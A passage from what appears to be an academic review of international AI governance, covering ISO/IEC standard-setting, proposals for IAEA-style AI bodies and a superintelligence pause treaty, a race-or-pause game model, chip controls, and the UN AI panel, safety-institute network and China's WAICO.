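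European countries usually have one national standards body, which tells firms about new projects and combines their views into a single position. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations, which compete with one another and earn much of their income by selling standards. These organisations treat news of international projects as a benefit for their own members. Nobody has the job of reconciling their positions, so American experts may contradict one another abroad.

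Büthe and Mattli also compared firms that were alike in size, exports, the expected cost of switching and some other respects. The European firms were about 7 percentage points more likely than the American ones to be often involved in international standard-setting, and 11.5 points less likely to be involved rarely or never. Governments seem to have played little part. Only 0.2 per cent of American firms said they often asked the Commerce Department to act for them, and one would expect more to have asked if Washington had been using its power on their behalf.

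Power still matters, because some firms regularly get rules that suit them while others pay to adapt. That power comes from how well a firm's national institutions fit the international ones, not from the size of its country's economy or army. Mattli and Büthe call this advantage largely accidental. European countries did not centralise their standards systems to win arguments at ISO, and those systems may have originated long before international standards became important.

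The United States could not easily stop the change. Launching a new project at ISO is easy, and large developing countries such as India and Brazil increasingly base their regulations on international standards, so American exporters that want to sell there have to meet them. This resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power because other countries can take away the option of relying on American standards. However, no small group of strong states planned it.

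Voting is a rival explanation. Each country has one vote at the final stage, so European bodies that agree on a position beforehand cast many votes, while the United States casts one. This could favour European firms even if American firms had perfect information. Voting does not explain why American firms heard about new standards later, so information probably mattered as well. The survey relied on firms' own accounts of how they influenced a standard, which they may have misjudged.

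In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli extended their research to the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose accounting rules apply to companies in more than 100 countries. They surveyed more than 2,000 firms in all and conducted over 200 interviews. American interests usually prevailed on the accounting board. In finance, the United States had a better-coordinated national system than Europe's more fragmented one. Neither a general European advantage in international bodies nor economic size can explain both results.

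### The committee on AI standards

ISO and the IEC set up a joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. They wanted it to lead the AI work of their joint committee on information technology and to guide other committees whose products use AI. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute, which represents the United States at ISO, took on the secretariat. The first chair, Wael William Diab, then worked for the Chinese company Huawei.

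These appointments gave people from both countries' institutions a role in the committee's work. Büthe and Mattli note that secretariats provide administrative support but can also influence the agenda. Still, we cannot tell from a chair's employer whose technical proposals the committee adopted. A better test would be to compare the committee's first drafts with existing practice in each country, as Büthe and Mattli did in their survey of older industries.

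Their theory suggests that China should do well, because its member of ISO is a government agency and should find it easier than the fragmented American system to present a single position. European bodies have the same advantage as before. But the theory is based on industries with established products and practices. In AI, a company at the technical frontier may know things that no national body can learn in time, which could help American firms despite their weaker coordination.

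*The Politics of International Standardization*, a newer dissertation on ISO as a whole, finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive ISO's work. It argues that countries can use standards to gain technological sovereignty (less dependence on foreign technology). This is a reason to expect national rivalry in the AI committee but does not show which country is winning.

By February 2025 the committee had members from 59 countries. It had published 21 standards and was working on eight more (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025, *Network architecture for global AI policy*). No other body had produced as many, yet these made up only about 11 per cent of the 254 AI standards that a British register listed as adopted or in development. Despite the shared benefit of a common standard, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineers' association, and ITU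 were also writing AI standards.

Governments have not tried to impose a new body for AI standards. A UN advisory body proposed a new UN body to coordinate them, but in the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, the General Assembly only called on existing standards bodies to collaborate. This fits Koremenos's treaty sample, in which states usually worked through existing organisations instead of founding new ones.

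Europe's own law also gives it influence. Companies can use technical standards to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, and the Act gives strong preference to international ones. Foreign firms that help to write a standard in the joint committee may therefore also influence what they must do to sell in Europe. But the European Commission has asked Europe's regional standards bodies to write additional standards. This gives Europe an alternative if the joint committee's standards do not suit the Act, which should strengthen its position in the committee.

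Some AI standards also differ from those for plugs and containers. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, describes how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. A manufacturer whose plugs do not fit loses customers at once, but a company that skips expensive safety checks may save money for years before anyone notices. ISO and the IEC can publish such standards, but regulators, courts or buyers have to find out whether companies comply.

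## What the theories are used to propose for AI

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea. Others wanted an IPCC for AI, or a counterpart to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel. Less than a year later, in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) wrote that the search for a single body had faded and that they expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies with none ranked above the others. They thought AI posed too many different problems for one organisation, and that the major powers were too divided to agree on one.

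Most proposals follow the reasoning of the functional theory. The writer starts with a harm that crosses borders, lists the tasks that would reduce it, finds an existing organisation that does something similar, and proposes an AI body modelled on it.

### From a job to a body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest early example. Its eleven authors included Duncan Snidal, one of the theorists behind the rational design project. Others worked for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the proposed institutions would regulate.

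"International Institutions for Advanced AI" argues that national rules may not be enough, because AI built in one country can harm people in another and governments that fear falling behind may regulate too little. It lists eight jobs for international bodies. Four concern research and access: studying AI safety, building agreement on its benefits and risks, developing advanced AI, and spreading access to it. The others are setting standards, helping countries apply them, checking compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The table shows the four bodies the paper suggests.

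| Proposed body | Main work | Precedents | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess benefits and risks | IPCC | Little research to assess, and political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor them | FATF, ICAO, IAEA | Slow standards, and states that will not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access | Gavi (a vaccine partnership), the IAEA's fuel bank | May spread dangerous technology, and access alone may not help poor countries |
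| AI Safety Project | Carry out joint safety research | CERN (the European physics laboratory) | Companies may withhold their models, and researchers may leave the companies that need them |

They are cautious about their own proposals, noting, for example, that the IPCC's latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was still thin. They also suggest offering access to the Collaborative's technology as a reward for accepting safety rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar exchange, and both risk spreading the technology that the rules are meant to control.

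Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating national policies
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- keeping conditions stable and responding to emergencies
- carrying out joint research
- distributing benefits or access

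Some critics warn that writers who model AI proposals on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check that each country's regulator applied minimum safety standards to companies, much as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluates governments. Countries with leading AI companies could then keep foreign inspectors away from those companies' secrets. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

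States usually prefer to leave punishment to others. If each of 40 members would lose one unit of income by refusing an outsider's goods, each would like the other 39 to refuse while it keeps trading. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making refusal a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading would save one unit but risk losing access to the other 39 markets.

A trade ban on decertified countries would work better against small countries than large ones. If AI helps to make almost everything, the ban would be expensive for the countries that impose it, as a trade ban would be in a climate treaty. Members would also have to be willing to decertify the United States or China, whose AI many of them use. Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) have not even agreed to blacklist Russia.

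The scheme covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, take up the military side. They classify arrangements by who governs (companies and other groups below the state, national governments, or states together) and by when they intervene (as developers build a technology, as it spreads, or as people use it). They think voluntary rules fail when breaking them pays well, and that national rules weaken when countries race to develop the technology. That leaves four options for military AI:

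- States keep the technology from spreading and agree on how those that have it may use it.
- States accept limits on development, with intrusive monitoring.
- One international body controls the most advanced AI.
- One country or company gets so far ahead that it dominates.

Only the first has a strong precedent as a joint arrangement, the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international monopoly for nuclear energy, and Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea partly because it would need less intrusive monitoring. They conclude that it is too early to say which of the first three options is most feasible.

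Governments have started with the least demanding ideas, creating a UN scientific panel and a network of national AI safety institutes, both discussed later. International certification, inspection and monopoly are still only proposals.

### What is the obstacle?

Koremenos and colleagues expected different obstacles to cooperation to require different kinds of international body, so the choice of body for AI depends on what is stopping governments from cooperating.

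One obstacle is ignorance about the technology. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, note that Britain has emphasised long-term dangers while the European Union has concentrated on harms already happening. A scientific panel might narrow such disagreements. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, only precise information about a threshold removed the temptation to free-ride. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous system.

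Governments may also misread one another. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports experts' warning that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The experts wanted both governments to prepare for such a crisis. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

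*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed later that month to hold talks on AI. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls them an AI dialogue. Two governments need only one link between them, so they did not need a central organisation to connect them.

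Fear of cheating would matter more if states agreed to limit AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With such a small lead, inspectors would be of little use if they took a year to find a secret project.

Conflict over who leads in AI is harder for an organisation to settle. Roberts and colleagues call the problems caused by anarchy, such as distrust and rivalry, first-order cooperation problems. They think these are especially severe for AI because governments see it as a source of both wealth and military strength. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American controls on chip exports were damaging the prospects for cooperation. Better information would not remove this dispute, since both governments know what the controls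 are for.

Second-order problems come from the existing organisations, which now have more members, deal with more complicated subjects and often overlap. For instance, four bodies write AI standards, so companies can look for the one that suits them. Roberts and colleagues would rather improve coordination between existing bodies than found a central one. They suggest that the OECD could provide expert guidance in the meantime.

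They also see some grounds for hope. Few countries can build the most advanced AI, so an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. The rivalry may also be less intense than American politicians assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it into a race.

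### When a pause is in a state's interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence usually say that each state would gain by continuing while the other stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model to find out when this is true. Two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a state whose rival wins safely gets 0. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states lose C. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused.

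The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause. With the technological uncertainty assumed here, a state that races while the other pauses has an 82 per cent chance.

| What a state can expect if | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
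| It pauses and the other races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| **Its best choice** | Race | Do what the other does | Pause |

At C = 1, the states face a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both race. When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, a state pauses only if it expects its rival to pause. Above about 8.9, it pauses whatever its rival does.

In this model, an inspectorate would be most useful when C is between those two figures, because each state would then pause if it could be sure that the other had. At a higher C, states would pause without an inspectorate. At a lower C, a state would want to race whatever an inspectorate showed about its rival, and deterring it would take a further penalty, such as the loss of future cooperation in the earlier inspectorate model.

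A lead for one side makes agreement harder. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused, and C = 2. The leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway and fears a disaster. The follower races, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Both pause only if C is at least about 3.6. Sharing the benefits makes agreement easier. If the loser of an equal contest kept 30 per cent of the prize, a mutual pause could hold once C reached about 0.8, instead of 1.6. Rivals therefore have a reason to settle how to share the benefits before they try to agree on a pause.

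The model makes pausing look more attractive than it may be, because it assumes that a state that pauses can still win and that its superintelligence is then certain to be safe. A real moratorium could delay the benefits for decades and still not solve the safety problem. The model also covers only a single decision, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores politics inside each country.

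They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful, and cite public letters, polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence that a pause is near, because a government can fund a safety institute and race to develop AI at the same time. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

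### A treaty led by two rivals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. The agreement would ban new training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Existing models would stay in use. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the upper limit.

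The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows why the draft also limits training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only two weeks to reach 10²². The rule on chips would therefore make the largest secret projects very slow, but it would do little to prevent runs just above the lower training limit.

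Better algorithms would let developers get more from the same amount of computing power, so the draft also restricts some AI research. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against states that refused to take part and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. This resembles the superpower cartel that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which two rivals cooperate to hold back everyone else. But the superpowers kept their own nuclear weapons, while under the draft the two leading states would also have to restrain themselves.

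Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the agreement might help authoritarian governments, but they think an uncontrolled race would be worse. They write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

### Can a dominant state promise restraint?

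A state that falls behind in AI may fear its rival as well as the technology. If it expects the leading state to use powerful AI to destroy it, it may attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use a lead in AI against them.

A promise backed by penalties that matter to a country today may mean little once AI has made that country far more powerful. The country's intentions can also change, because it gets new leaders or because its present leaders are tempted by their new power.

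A state cannot prove its good intentions just by spending money. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to any state, and an aggressive state would gain another 80 by later overpowering its rivals. A peaceful state would pay up to 20 to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive one would pay up to 100 to look peaceful, so paying 20 does not show which kind of state it is. A deposit that the state loses if it attacks would work better, but it would have to be worth more than the 80 an aggressive state would gain by attacking.

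Keohane relies on reputation to make promises credible, but reputation may also stop mattering to a state that no longer needs partners. The strongest assurance would be to build AI that could not, or would not, help overpower other countries. Rivals would then have to check every known system and make sure no secret ones existed. An international organisation could hold the deposit or inspect the systems, but a state able to overpower its rivals could probably ignore the organisation too.

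Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the situation governments actually face. Rivals do not know whether AI can give one country such dominance, whether the United States will get it first, or whether it would use that dominance against them. A few imperfect measures might therefore reassure them enough to prevent an attack.

### A need does not create a body

The main objection to most of these proposals is that the need for a body doesn't mean governments will create one. Roberts and colleagues point out that the IAEA and the IPCC arose in conditions very different from today's. States were creating many organisations when they founded the IAEA, and decades of scientific cooperation preceded the IPCC. AI governance has neither that scientific foundation nor broad agreement about the danger. The failed plan of 1946 also shows that governments can describe a need in detail and still not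 meet it.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's later book on AI governance, makes the related criticism that Maas often writes about what "we" should do about AI without distinguishing between governments, international bodies and companies. They have different kinds of power and different interests, so a design that would benefit all of them together may have no one willing to build it.

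Defenders can reply that they are offering designs rather than forecasts. Ho and colleagues leave open whether new bodies are needed, and Scher and colleagues want a text ready in case governments change their minds. A crisis can briefly make ambitious plans possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe found for the years after the Second World War. Officials who already have a draft can then act more quickly, although the postwar plans still failed.

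Some proposals also include incentives for states to join. Trager and colleagues propose access to markets, and Ho and colleagues suggest access to technology. These incentives help explain why a state would join an existing scheme, but not why the first few would pay to set it up. Roberts and colleagues' alternative, having existing bodies work together, faces a milder form of the same difficulty, because governments that will not found a new body may not want the existing ones to cooperate either.

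### Are chips like uranium?

Nuclear energy is the most common comparison for AI bodies with inspection powers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. These works usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause enormous harm. They also list important differences: companies rather than governments lead AI development, billions of people use the results, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

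Inspectors cannot easily find or count software, so many writers look for a physical ingredient to control, as the IAEA controls uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate because the largest AI systems need thousands of them and companies in only a few countries can make them.

| | Nuclear material | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can supply it?** | Relatively few states can enrich uranium or separate plutonium | A few countries dominate production |
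| **Can inspectors detect it?** | Radiation helps to reveal it | Chips emit no radiation, though large data centres use a lot of power |
| **How much does a dangerous project need?** | A fairly stable amount | Less each year, as algorithms improve |
| **Can others copy the result?** | Each new bomb needs more material | Anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them |

Roberts and colleagues say that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that nuclear technology has. Supporters of chip controls disagree, but the two sides are partly discussing different stages. Building the most advanced models requires scarce equipment. Using a finished model requires much less, and a government that controls chips cannot recall a model after someone has published its files.

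The number of chips needed also falls quickly. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a project that needs 16,000 chips today would need 160 in four years and 16 in six. An inspectorate would have to keep lowering its limits, eventually to the point where they covered equipment that small firms and universities own. Restrictions on chips can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but they become harder to enforce over time.

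Inspection might also destroy the value of what it examines. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an opponent knows about it, whereas explosives remain as powerful after they are counted. Baker is more optimistic and argues, in a study that Hatz reviews, that governments could make AI agreements about as verifiable as nuclear ones if they focused on chips and developed verification methods early enough.

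Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It lets writers draw on established ideas about deterrence, learn from past failures and discuss ambitious plans more easily. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that an AI inspectorate would work. Hatz also selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations, so the review probably overstates how useful researchers find that history.

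Nuclear history also suggests that control of the material matters as much as its scarcity. The Soviet Union had its own uranium and could join the IAEA without depending on its rivals. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips and have used this to hold back China, the country whose cooperation they would most need. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that rivals will not accept a plan that preserves one country's lead, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

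## The AI bodies founded since 2023

The United Nations has created a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, a group of mostly rich countries has linked its testing institutes, and China is setting up an organisation that offers training and technology. Governments have given none of their new AI bodies an inspectorate, and none has existed long enough for anyone to judge its results. Their origins are easier to study because the proposals, votes and membership lists are recent and public, though most internal papers are still closed.

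### Forty scientists at the UN

The plan for the panel came from experts appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres to advise on AI. Their September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build skills, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. It also discussed whether the world needed an international AI agency. Days later, governments promised the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact. They began consultations on the panel in January 2025, and the General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations.

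This beginning fits Johnson's account of how international officials help found new bodies. Guterres had chosen the advisers, and they had a list of proposals ready when governments began to negotiate. But governments agreed first to the proposals that required only reading and discussion. They may later agree to some of the others. In July 2026 Guterres said that more than 20 countries had joined a UN network for building AI skills and that the UN would soon propose a fund, according to Caixin Global.

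The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from one country. Each year they summarise existing research, without recommending policies or covering military AI. The IPCC was an obvious model, but governments do not approve the AI panel's summaries line by line as they do the IPCC's. This prevents a few governments from holding up its reports, as some are doing at the IPCC, but makes it easier for governments to disown the findings. The AI panel includes scientists from every region but not policymakers, whose involvement Bolin thought developing countries needed to see.

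Governments kept control over who sits on the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members Guterres had recommended. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

Hegemonic stability theory cannot explain this vote. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, opposed the panel but could not stop it, because the Assembly decides by majority and the panel needs little from any one state. The United States and its companies could still make the panel less useful, because its members cannot test an unreleased AI model without the developer's permission, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere from almost anywhere.

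On a functional reading, the panel mainly helps governments that have few AI experts of their own. Its reports are free to all, so a country without an AI laboratory gains much more from them than the United States or China does. This would explain the panel's broad support, though many governments may have voted for it simply because they gave up nothing by doing so.

The AI panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026, five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The climate panel's first assessment came 21 months after its first session. The AI panel describes its analysis as balanced, meaning without undue optimism or pessimism, and calls AI's potential benefits enormous. A shared survey of the evidence could narrow disagreements between governments, but a young science is unlikely to match the precision that changed the results in the threshold experiments.

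The UN General Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Its broad agenda includes computing power and skills in developing countries, the compatibility of national rules, human rights and human oversight of AI. Covering so many subjects should make it easier for governments to trade concessions, but they have none to trade there yet because the meeting ends in a summary by its co-chairs rather than an agreement.

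### Why Washington voted no

At the February vote, the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

This makes more sense as a worry about what might come next than as a description of the panel, which controls nothing. If international organisations can create demand for their own work, as Barnett and Finnemore argue, a government that does not want international rules on AI may oppose even a body that only studies the risks.

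The change of president in January 2025 explains the shift in the American position better than the country's lead in AI does. A theory of power would predict that the leading country opposes common rules, because it has the most to lose from them. But the United States led in AI both before and after the change of president, and in 2024 it supported international cooperation. That March it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote, and in November it hosted the launch of the network of AI safety institutes.

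President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI on the first day of his new term. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which described AI as a race the United States had to win and complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation. In December 2025 the administration also ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws it considered harmful. Putnam's two-level game suggests that the international and domestic disputes are linked, because a UN report on the dangers of AI could strengthen the states' case for their laws.

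Rivalry with China also affects American policy. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, while supporting international talks on AI safety. Domestic politics explains why American policy towards the UN changed, but concern about relative gains has lasted under both Biden and Trump.

### The institutes that dropped "safety"

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Their staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to work towards a network of such institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South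 Korea and the United States.

The functional theory explains this network well. If two institutes ask a model differently worded questions, they may get different results, and neither can tell whether the model or the test caused the difference. The American, British and Singaporean institutes therefore ran a joint trial on a model from Meta to compare their methods. This is mostly a coordination problem, since no institute gains much by using a test that nobody else can interpret, and the founders created an informal body.

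The choice of members is harder to interpret, because two possible motives would have produced much the same list. The founders may have wanted partners who shared their political values, or governments they could trust with sensitive information about American and British models. Either motive could explain why China was not a founding member, although it has some of the world's leading AI developers.

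The British and American institutes have worked together more closely than the network as a whole. In late 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. It is unclear how much the institutes tell the other members about unreleased models, since access depends on agreements with the companies.

The network's purpose changed when its leading members gave their own institutes new aims. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its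 coordinator.

An informal network was a weak way for the Biden administration to bind its successor, if it hoped to do so. Governments had agreed on the plan in May, so fear of Trump probably did not determine the timing of the launch, which came two weeks after his election. The new administration did not abandon the network, which was not among the 66 organisations the United States withdrew from in January 2026. Reliable tests are useful both to governments that fear AI and to those that want to sell it abroad. The network has therefore survived, as the functional theory would predict, though its aims owe more to politics in Washington and London.

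### China founds an organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its action plan and a month before the UN created its panel. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with Guterres present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, Yicai reported, citing a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman.

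Governments signed the WAICO agreement less than a year after China proposed the organisation, whereas the IAEA's statute took almost three years from Eisenhower's speech. The United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on the IAEA, but WAICO's founders did not need to satisfy the United States or most of its allies, because those countries stayed out.

The agreement creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law. The Council makes decisions and the Secretariat carries them out. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the Council may also set up working groups and admit observers.

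WAICO will be a formal international organisation, unlike the network of institutes, because it has a treaty, a secretariat and more than three member states. A functional theorist might have expected it to be informal, since training programmes don't need a treaty and AI changes quickly. Roger's distinction between ministries and technical agencies explains the choice better. China's premier proposed WAICO and its foreign minister signed the agreement, while the network began with testing institutes.

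SESEC lists WAICO's three priorities as building AI skills and access, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents WAICO as a response to developing countries' demand for help in closing the technological divide. Some leaders expressed that demand in Shanghai. Caixin Global reports that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power, and that Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. Both spoke as guests at a Chinese conference, so their statements are better evidence of what they wanted from China than of whether they wanted a new organisation.

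China could provide much of this help through separate agreements, without an organisation. At the conference, President Xi Jinping committed China to providing 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If the places went only to the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. He also promised 30 countries a weather-warning system.

China might still want an organisation for the reason Abbott and Snidal call laundering. A government that does not want to look dependent on Beijing may more readily accept help from a body it belongs to. China gains a secretariat in Shanghai and a standing audience for its views. This argument holds only if members have some real influence, since a body that merely passed on Chinese decisions would not hide their dependence for long.

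### Is it a rival to the UN?

Morse and Keohane's theory of competitive regime creation fits China's relations with Western clubs such as the network of institutes and the Global Partnership on AI. The Partnership now has the same members as the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China belongs to neither the network nor the Partnership, so it cannot change them from within, but it can offer partners open models and equipment.

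The theory fits China's relations with the UN less well. China has as much access to the Dialogue as any other member and voted for the panel. It also proposed WAICO before either UN body existed, so it cannot have done so out of disappointment with their work. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but Caixin Global points out that it operates outside the UN system.

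WAICO could still affect the UN's work. Magliveras reports suggestions that China will use the organisation to influence UN discussions, and adds that if it produced binding rules on AI, the UN would have reason to involve it in the Dialogue. Members that stress national sovereignty seem unlikely to agree to binding rules, but coordinating their votes would be easier. If every UN member voted, the 38 founding members could supply more than a third of the 97 votes needed for a majority in the General Assembly. But many of them have close ties to other powers and may not vote together.

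Standards are another possible area of competition. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. The joint ISO and IEC committee already does this. WAICO would complement that committee if it helped its members adopt the committee's standards, but if it promoted separate Chinese ones, foreign firms might have to adapt their products for 38 markets.

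Only the second possibility would give China much go-it-alone power. A country that stays out of WAICO today loses some training places and a seat on the Council, but it can still download the open models that Chinese companies publish. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but Thailand was not among the 37 states that signed in July. Governments apparently thought they would lose little by waiting.

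### Fifteen instruments compared

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to compare WAICO with other bodies. The researchers wrote it in June 2026, before governments signed the agreement, so they had to code a proposal. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth in Brazil, which later became a founding member of WAICO. They report no competing interests and have published their data.

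They chose 15 prominent agreements, strategies and organisations and coded each one from a public document. They recorded how each admits members and gave it a point for each of five features, which were a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored its emphasis on various principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

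The table gives some of their results. Breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state.

| | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formal features (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 AI initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
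| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | European Union members | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines membership open to every state, no test of political values and an agenda centred on development. Only China's 2023 initiative comes close, but it is a declaration rather than an organisation. None of the eight Western or like-minded instruments gets the highest score for attention to development, while six of the other seven do.

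The index may make WAICO look more distinctive than it is. Three principles add to the score and only two reduce it, so a body that strongly emphasised all five would score +1, not 0. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1. It is also open to all and gets the top mark for development, and a half-point change on one principle would give it the same score as China's initiative. Guey and colleagues accept that others might score individual cases differently, and they have not yet tested whether independent coders would agree.

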